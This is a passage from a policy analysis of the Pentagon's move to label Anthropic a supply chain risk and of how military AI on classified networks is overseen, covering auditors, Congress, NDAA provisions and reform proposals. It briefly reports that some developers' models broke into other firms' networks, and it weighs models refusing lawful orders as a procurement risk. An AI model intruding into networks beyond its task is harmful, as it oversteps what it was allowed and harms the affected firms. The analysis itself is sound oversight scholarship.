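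The number of briefs on each side is weak evidence of who is right, and Thayer's point about intent is serious. Military planners assess a supplier by what could go wrong, so they would worry about a sole supplier with a labor dispute or a weak balance sheet, even though neither involves malice. The Department was relying on a single frontier model during a war, so a disagreement over terms could have left it without one. Thayer's argument best supports having a second supplier and buying from someone else. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a commentary welcoming the ruling, Eastman (2026) similarly argues that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Lin agreed that the Department could choose its vendor. It is harder to see why the Department also had to label the company a security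 risk and bar it from other firms' defense work.

Government lawyers answered that ending Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude from products that other contractors sold to the Department. Lin replied that Michael's memo never mentioned this problem and that ordinary rules already keep a banned company out of most large subcontracts. However, those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, and a contractor might have argued that Claude was one. The Department could have closed that gap by writing a ban on Claude into its contracts, a step its chief information officer ordered that same week anyway.

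### The industry's argument

Four technology trade groups, including CCIA and TechNet, filed a joint brief for Anthropic under the name Industry Trade Associations (2026). After Anthropic lost, CCIA called the decision troubling, arguing that it widens the range of conduct that counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain about where they stand. Contractors have good reason to worry about uncertainty whichever side was right, because a company can plan around a strict rule more easily than around a power that an official may or may not use.

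Trade associations for government contractors described the immediate effects to Lin in the spring as "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Their members had no clear guidance on what to do when Claude had already helped produce something they were selling to the government. Some had to re-engineer their products to keep their defense contracts. Much of this confusion came from Hegseth's broad announcement of 27 February, which the courts have since blocked, so a future exclusion under Section 4713 alone should cause less confusion. The exclusion would still apply to every subcontractor that used the product in its work for the Department.

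### Whether enforcing a limit is itself a risk

Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier's own restrictions can count as a supply chain risk. Henderson's warning about contractors that enforce their limits goes beyond the facts of the case, in which the company had also refused a term that the Department considered essential. The ruling doesn't require the Department to exclude anyone. But a later defense secretary, or the head of a civilian agency, could use the same reasoning against a supplier solely because its model refused too many requests.

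OpenAI is the most obvious example of another vendor exposed to exclusion. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but claims full discretion over its safety stack. If one of its models refused a lawful order, the Department could cite the same kinds of facts that counted against Anthropic: built-in restrictions, failed tasks and doubt about whether the product would work when needed. Google is less exposed if, as reported, it has promised to adjust its filters on request. Reflection is less exposed still, because the Department could retrain its open model itself.

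The power to exclude also increases what a developer can expect to lose by refusing the Department's terms. In an invented example, a developer earns $50 million a year from its own Pentagon contract and $250 million from contractors that build its model into defense products. If it rejects a term and the Department goes elsewhere, it loses $50 million. If there is also a 30 percent chance that the Department excludes it, ending the contractor revenue too, the expected loss rises to $125 million (50 + 0.3 × 250). The threat is therefore most effective against companies whose technology is already widely used in the defense industry. Anthropic estimated that the government's actions, taken together, would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent. More than a hundred business customers also contacted the company to ask about the designation.

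Having several suppliers makes the Department's threat to exclude one more believable, because the Department loses less when others are ready to replace it. But it also makes the exclusion harder to justify in law. Both statutes require a finding that no milder measure is reasonably available, and a Department with three approved models can usually solve its problem by switching to another model. A court that took this requirement seriously would give suppliers some protection, which would grow as the Department added vendors.

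A cautious supplier may respond by making only promises that repeat existing law, as most of OpenAI's published clauses do, or by settling disagreements quietly. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the D.C. Circuit's ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions would also discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. Speech probably still has more protection than contract terms, because the majority upheld the exclusion on the understanding that the Department had not punished Anthropic for its views on regulation.

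A supplier has more room to refuse when no competitor can match its product. Lin cited news reports from April, about six weeks after the designation, that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model.

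## Who checks the process, and what goes unchecked

Two courts examined Anthropic's exclusion closely because the company sued. If a model on a classified network makes mistakes, hardly anyone outside the Department will have the evidence to go to court, so checking those models falls mostly to the Pentagon's own officials, government auditors and Congress.

### The overseers

| Overseer | Main powers | Access to classified work |
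|---|---|---|
| Chief Digital and AI Office | Buys models, writes AI guidance and runs evaluations | Full, as part of the Department |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Approves test plans for major weapons programs and reports results to Congress | Full |
| Inspector general | Audits any part of the Department, though the defense secretary can halt work on some national security matters | Broad |
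| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Audits for Congress and recommends changes | Cleared auditors, though intelligence work is harder to reach |
| Congressional committees | Write laws, withhold money and summon officials | Members have it, but only some of their staff do |
| Press and public | Request records and sue for them | None |

The Chief Digital and AI Office (now the Super Intelligence Office) knows the models best but has the least independence. It signed the four agreements of 2025, and since August of that year it has answered to Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the case for excluding the company. Its officials have little reason to publish a poor result for a model they chose. The office published the results of its medical chatbot trial but has released nothing comparable for a model on a classified network.

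The Department has tried to check suppliers by questionnaire before, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. In 2021, Defense Innovation Unit guidelines asked vendors to explain on worksheets how they prevented tampering with their models and measured performance. A review the next year found that companies often left out basic details about how their algorithms worked. It also found that the Department lacked the staff and tools to check the answers and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". The unit took the guidelines off its website in 2025.

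Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than the armed services would judge whether new weapons worked. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the director's office from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader). He also ended its contractor support and said the changes would save more than $300 million a year. Toh and Ayoub count 268 weapons systems under the office's oversight, which is almost six for each remaining staff member, compared with fewer than three before the cut.

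Even a fully staffed office might not have tested the chatbots. It works mainly on major weapons programs, and a commercial model under a prototype agreement doesn't appear to be one. Maven might be one, now that the Department's leaders have directed that it become a program of record. The Department hasn't said whether the director has tested Maven with its new models.

The inspector general's 2021 audits of reciprocity and other transactions, described earlier, covered the procedures around AI systems. The office's most relevant product audit, in 2022, was of the Army's augmented-reality headset. Auditors found that program officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would find it comfortable in the field. The program had cost about $1.5 billion by 2023, when a congressman disclosed that most soldiers who tried the headset had reported at least one physical impairment.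 The inspector general can therefore find serious faults in a prototype, but only after the Department has spent much of the money. The office doesn't appear to have published an audit of the frontier model agreements.

GAO works for Congress, so the defense secretary can't stop its audits, but GAO can only recommend changes. In 2022 it told the Department to improve how it compiled its inventory of AI projects. Later it listed the AI requirements that applied to federal agencies as of July 2025 and found ten executive branch groups with some role in overseeing or advising on AI. The two groups named in its summary, the National AI Advisory Committee and the National AI Initiative Office, deal mainly with national policy, not with what runs on military networks.

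### How much Congress can see

The congressional committees have the strongest powers to check the process. The defense policy law for 2026 holds back some money for a program to connect the services' command systems until the Pentagon explains how it will measure progress. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that the Senate's bill for 2027 would limit officials' travel until they meet certain objectives. Field writes that the year's disputes over the Iran war and the firing of senior officers had strained relations between Congress and the Pentagon. She also found that lawmakers were frustrated that the Pentagon had not made full use of the flexible buying powers they had given it. Congress is therefore pushing the Pentagon to move faster while asking it for more evidence.

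Much of what the committees learn comes from reports the Department writes about itself. Congress required just over 500 reports in 2000 and more than 1,400 by 2020, according to GAO figures in ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. The Department can take three to six months just to identify the requirements and assign them to teams. To save time, officials have begun drafting some of the reports with AI. One official called an AI-written report "the best report we’ve written in the past five years". It's unclear how the Pentagon checks these drafts for accuracy. A committee reading a report on the reliability of military AI would want to know whether a model wrote it and who verified the figures.

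Congress also has few technical staff of its own. Toh and Ayoub argue that budget cuts, including the closure of its Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s, have left lawmakers relying on industry experts with an interest in the outcome.

Reporters and researchers have to request documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts classified material and trade secrets. Those exemptions cover most of what an AI contract contains. The Intercept got its 400 pages only by suing. Public databases of awards leave out classified contracts, and Toh and Ayoub report that in 2024 and 2025 the Pentagon also removed some entries, including contracts for drone and satellite surveillance. The public has learned more about classified AI from lawsuits than from any overseer. For example, it learned from the Anthropic case that the company couldn't see the prompts that military users typed.

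### The defense policy act for 2026

The National Defense Authorization Act is the annual law that sets defense policy. President Trump signed the version for fiscal year 2026 on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The table lists its main deadlines on the security and testing of military AI.

| Section | What the Department must do | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
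|---|---|---|---|
| 1535 | Set up a committee on advanced AI | 1 April 2026 | Passed, no public confirmation |
| 1512 | Adopt one security policy for all its AI | 180 days after signing, or 16 June 2026 | Passed, no public confirmation |
| 1513 | Send Congress a first status report on security rules for the AI it buys | Mid-June 2026 | Passed, no public confirmation |
| 1533 | Set up a team to assess AI models | June 2026 | Passed, no public confirmation |
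| 1512 | Report to Congress on how it secures AI and where the gaps are | 31 August 2026 | Passed, no public confirmation |
| 1533 | Finish a framework for assessing models | June 2027 | Not yet due |
| 1533 | Assess its major AI systems | 2028 | Not yet due |

The Department doesn't appear to have publicly confirmed meeting any of the deadlines that have passed, though it may have met some, since the reports go to committees and can be classified. The Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets*, a commentary on Section 1513, noted that the June date had passed but didn't say whether Congress received the report. According to War on the Rocks, the Department missed its own deadline for the first demonstrations of a group of AI projects and has not reported their status.

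Section 1533 comes closest to filling the testing gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a Department-wide framework with standards for model performance, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with the Department's ethical principles. The Chief Digital and AI Office leads the assessment team, so the buyer also assesses the models. The team must disband by 2030, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*.

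The framework is due about 13 months after the agreements with the eight companies, which is slow by industry standards. A developer that releases eight versions a year would release about nine in that time, and users on classified networks may have several of them before a common standard exists. Hegseth issued his 30-day rule for new models three weeks after the act became law, so program managers have to follow both the rule and the act, as Courtney points out.

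Section 1513 requires the Department to build its AI security rules into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a program for checking that contractors protect sensitive data. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the program's second phase, due to start on 10 November, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The Department can still write the rules, but one of the main ways to enforce them is on hold.

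Several other sections bear on classified networks:

- Section 1507 stops the defense secretary from eliminating certain cyber red teams, which attack the Department's own systems to find weaknesses, unless he first sends Congress a certification. It protects people who test networks, which doesn't help much with a model that gives wrong answers.
- Section 1521 requires the time limits for authorizing officials described earlier.
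- Section 1532 bans AI from DeepSeek and other companies tied to China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, with waivers for research and some security missions.
- Section 1534 creates a task force to set common requirements for isolated environments in which staff can experiment with AI.
- Section 6603 tells the intelligence agencies to set testing standards for common uses of AI and deals specifically with publicly available models in classified environments.

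Section 6603 addresses this subject more directly than anything Congress wrote for the Pentagon. Its criteria include performance, safety and lawfulness, so an intelligence agency that follows it should learn more about a model than it would from an Assess Only security review.

According to Lawfare, Section 1061 gives Congress more information about autonomous weapons, including the Department's legal analysis. Congress also considered looser rules in the same bill. In *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, Gledhill warned in 2025 that the draft would reduce the cost data contractors must disclose and the testing that shows whether their products work.

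### The act for 2027

The House Armed Services Committee approved H.R. 8800, its bill for the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), on 4 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). MeriTalk reported 12 votes against it, all from Democrats. The Senate committee sent its own version, S. 4784, to the full Senate on 15 June. By mid-October the House had passed its bill, but the Senate had not yet voted on its version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). The two chambers don't appear to have published an agreed text by early December, so everything below is a proposal.

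Section numbers restart each year, and sections 1512 and 1513 of the House bill are unrelated to the sections with the same numbers in the 2026 act. The numbers here come from the May subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* and may have changed since.

| Provision | What it would do |
|---|---|
| House, Section 1501 | Create a program to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities |
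| House, Section 1512 | Have the Chief Digital and AI Office write a framework for bringing models onto the Department's AI platforms quickly |
| House, Section 1513 | Update the policy on autonomous weapons and extend it to AI that influences decisions to use force |
| House, Section 1521 | Plan the modernization of Top Secret networks, including their AI computing |
| Senate, provision by Mark Kelly | Keep humans in authority over the use of lethal force |

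The incident program would help most with the problems that have come up in practice. If an analyst on one command's network noticed that a model confused two ship classes, the program would let the Department warn other commands that use the same model. At present, such a warning may depend on the analyst knowing whom to call.

House Section 1513 would close a gap in the existing rules. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons applies to the weapon, so a model that only recommends targets largely falls outside it. The bill would cover AI that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" such decisions, which describes Maven well. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's provision in the Senate bill, which has a similar aim but concerns who makes the decision.

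The rapid deployment framework carries more risk because it is designed for speed and would put security, authorization and governance under the office that wants the models installed. It could still be an improvement if it gave every vendor the same published requirements, which suppliers now lack.

Other proposals would make more information public. In a draft from the House Rules Committee (2026), an amendment from Representative Valerie Foushee would require a report on AI risks with an unclassified summary within 30 days. It isn't clear whether the House adopted it. A separate Senate bill, S. 4656, concerns the Department's contracts with frontier AI developers. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to add safeguards to the act.

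### What goes unchecked

Nobody outside the Department can say which models run on which classified networks. President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum requires agencies to keep an inventory of high-impact AI uses, but not to show it to Congress. Toh and Ayoub report that the military's AI inventories are secret, although unclassified spending alone covered more than 800 projects in 2023. The Department has a fair reason for some secrecy, because an enemy who knows which version a command uses can practice attacks on the public copy. But Michael has named ChatGPT and Grok as the models in Maven, so the names of developers can't be very sensitive.

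No office has a published duty to assess the suppliers as a group. An authorizing official judges one system, and the Defense Information Systems Agency judges one cloud service at a time. The framework under Section 1533 covers performance, testing, security and ethics, but the published summary doesn't mention dependence. Someone should count how many of the approved models share a cloud, an integrator or a testing firm. The evidence for this gap is weaker than the evidence for the others because it rests on an absence of public documents, and the Department may have done the count in secret.

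The Department's AI security guide distinguishes between a model's security approval and its fitness for a task, but security approval is usually the only result the Department announces. Approval may not guarantee security either. In September 2025, an Army memo described "critical deficiencies" in an AI-enabled battlefield communications system from Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and other contractors. The Army could not control what users were able to see or do in it. To the Army's credit, its own reviewers found the problems, and it says it dealt with them immediately.

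An agreement can move from prototype to operational use without a public test in between, as OpenAI's did. The Army's augmented-reality headset shows how this can go wrong. It also began under a prototype agreement, and the Army spent heavily on it before deciding how to judge it. Soldiers complain when a bad headset makes them ill, but they may not notice a model's mistake, because it can look exactly like a correct answer.

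Many of the rules for civilian AI also don't apply to national security systems. The White House's budget office requires civilian agencies to support their assessments of high-impact AI with specific measurements, but the 2024 memorandum makes these optional for national security systems. The memorandum also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive safeguards that would seriously impede critical operations or increase risks to safety. The officer can renew these one-year waivers indefinitely. Toh and Ayoub doubt that a safeguard meant to reduce risk could increase it. One sometimes could, for instance if a test took a missile warning tool offline, but an exception for such cases would need much narrower wording. As of March 2026, the Trump administration was still deciding how to change the memorandum.

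Under the 2025 agreements, suppliers forecast the risks of their own products. According to the AI Now Institute, Heidy Khlaaf called this a conflict of interest and later questioned whether companies whose models had broken into other firms' networks were fit to help design safeguards. The incidents only partly support her, because Anthropic was much more open about its own than Google was about its. Self-reporting depends on the company, so the Department needs a way to check it. Toh and Ayoub add that the Department has relied on Scale AI, one of its vendors, to develop a framework for testing language models.

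The Department doesn't appear to have published a list of the requirements that Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board has waived. An article on procurement law, *Governance as a “Blocker”*, argues that the Department is expanding its power to make exceptions while retirements, buyouts and layoffs shrink the workforce needed to use that power well. Since 2025 Congress has required reports on waivers of the autonomous weapons directive, and it could ask for similar reports on the board's waivers.

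The redacted "System Oversight" section in OpenAI's amendment is weaker evidence of a gap. The public cannot read it, but committee members can ask to, and it may give OpenAI's staff real powers. The redaction is a good reason to ask for disclosure, but it does not show that nobody oversees the system.

### The Department's replies

Officials answer critics of their oversight much as they answered Anthropic. Toh and Mullins report that Michael concluded from that dispute that no single company should control the military's rules. On this view, the law already governs what a soldier may do, regardless of the software.

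The Constitution and the surveillance statutes bind the government with or without a contract term. Tillipman (2026) agrees in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, but objects that the government is the first interpreter of those laws, and often the only one during an operation. Existing law also sets no standard for how often a model may be wrong. If a model's summary leaves out the sentence that would have stopped a strike, the officer who relied on it may have broken no rule.

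The Department also points to commanders, who remain responsible for every use of force. That responsibility works as a check only if they have enough time and information. At the Iran war's rate of roughly a thousand potential targets a day, ten minutes of checking for each would take 167 hours a day, or about 14 people on 12-hour shifts. That staffing is feasible, so commanders who want real checks can have the time for them. But they would also need the model's error rates on that kind of target, and the Department hasn't said whether it provides them. Toh and Ayoub point out that the Department's procedure for investigating civilian harm doesn't address AI's role in a decision, so commanders may not learn from earlier mistakes either.

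Another reply is that Congress can receive in secret what the public can't see. This is the Department's best answer, because the committees have cleared members and staff and can cut off funding. Such reporting already covers some decisions, such as excluding a supplier or awarding a large production deal after a prototype. But it doesn't cover the inventory of AI uses, and an expanded prototype agreement can stay below the threshold for notice. Members who learn of a problem in a classified briefing also can't tell voters about it, which weakens their main means of pressing the Department to fix it.

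### Two proposals for reform

Toh and Ayoub propose a long list of checks, most of which would strengthen existing bodies. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks contracts can't govern surveillance, targeting or intelligence oversight, and briefly concludes that Congress and the courts must decide those matters. Neither work gives a budget, so the costs in the table are rough judgments.

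| Proposal | Whose | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expand the operational test office and have it test more AI | Toh and Ayoub | Around $300 million a year to undo the 2025 cut, going by Hegseth's savings figure, and more to expand beyond it |
| Publish unclassified summaries of high-impact AI uses | Toh and Ayoub | Staff time and some help to adversaries |
| Limit waivers to one year and to specific security threats | Toh and Ayoub | Delays to some urgent projects |
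| Negotiate data rights that allow audits | Toh and Ayoub | Higher prices, and some developers may refuse |
| Require certified cost data on contracts from $750,000 | Toh and Ayoub | Accounting work that could deter new suppliers |
| Ask GAO to review the Department's AI safeguards | Toh and Ayoub | Auditors' time |
| Write limits on military AI into law | Both | Slow to pass and to update |
| Have courts settle disputed uses | Tillipman | Years of delay, and few people able to sue |

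Restoring the test office would be the most expensive item with a known price, but it would take less than 0.03 percent of the nearly $1.1 trillion defense budget given in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. Delay is the harder problem. If the office had to test every new version before release, the 30-day rule would fail, so the office would do better to test each model's main military uses and leave routine updates to the commands.

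The GAO review would be the easiest place to start because the leaders of the armed services committees can request it without a new law. They could also ask GAO to count the hosts and integrators that the approved models share, which no office has a published duty to do.

If Congress changed only the threshold, the proposal on cost data would not cover the agreements with OpenAI and the others, because other transaction agreements are exempt from the rule. It would not cover Maven's licenses either, because the Department buys them as a commercial product. Toh and Ayoub also want a narrower definition of "commercial", which would matter more for Palantir.

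Tillipman explains why contract terms are a poor substitute for law. A contract binds only the parties that signed it, and the usual remedy in government contracting is money paid long after the event. Other transaction agreements don't come under the Contract Disputes Act, which gives ordinary contractors a set procedure for disputes, so a company has only the remedies it negotiated. If a model reaches users through an integrator, the terms may be in a separate agreement between two companies. She also cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

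Competition among vendors strengthens her argument. She quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling staff that at least one rival, presumably xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want". A statute would apply to all eight companies and to any that replace them.

Statutes have drawbacks that Tillipman says little about. The defense act passes once a year, while leading models change every few weeks, so a law that named particular techniques would soon be out of date. Congress could avoid this by regulating uses, for instance by requiring a warrant before an agency searches purchased location data about Americans. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a bipartisan bill that Toh and Ayoub support, takes a similar approach. Under such a rule, analysts would lose some quick searches and sometimes a lead.

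Relying on the courts, as she suggests, is less promising. Toh and Ayoub note that judges almost never examine the conduct of war or secret surveillance, and neither suppliers nor the people affected are likely to bring many cases. A court that reviews requests in secret and in advance, as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court does for some wiretaps, could handle searches of Americans' data but could not review a thousand targets a day.
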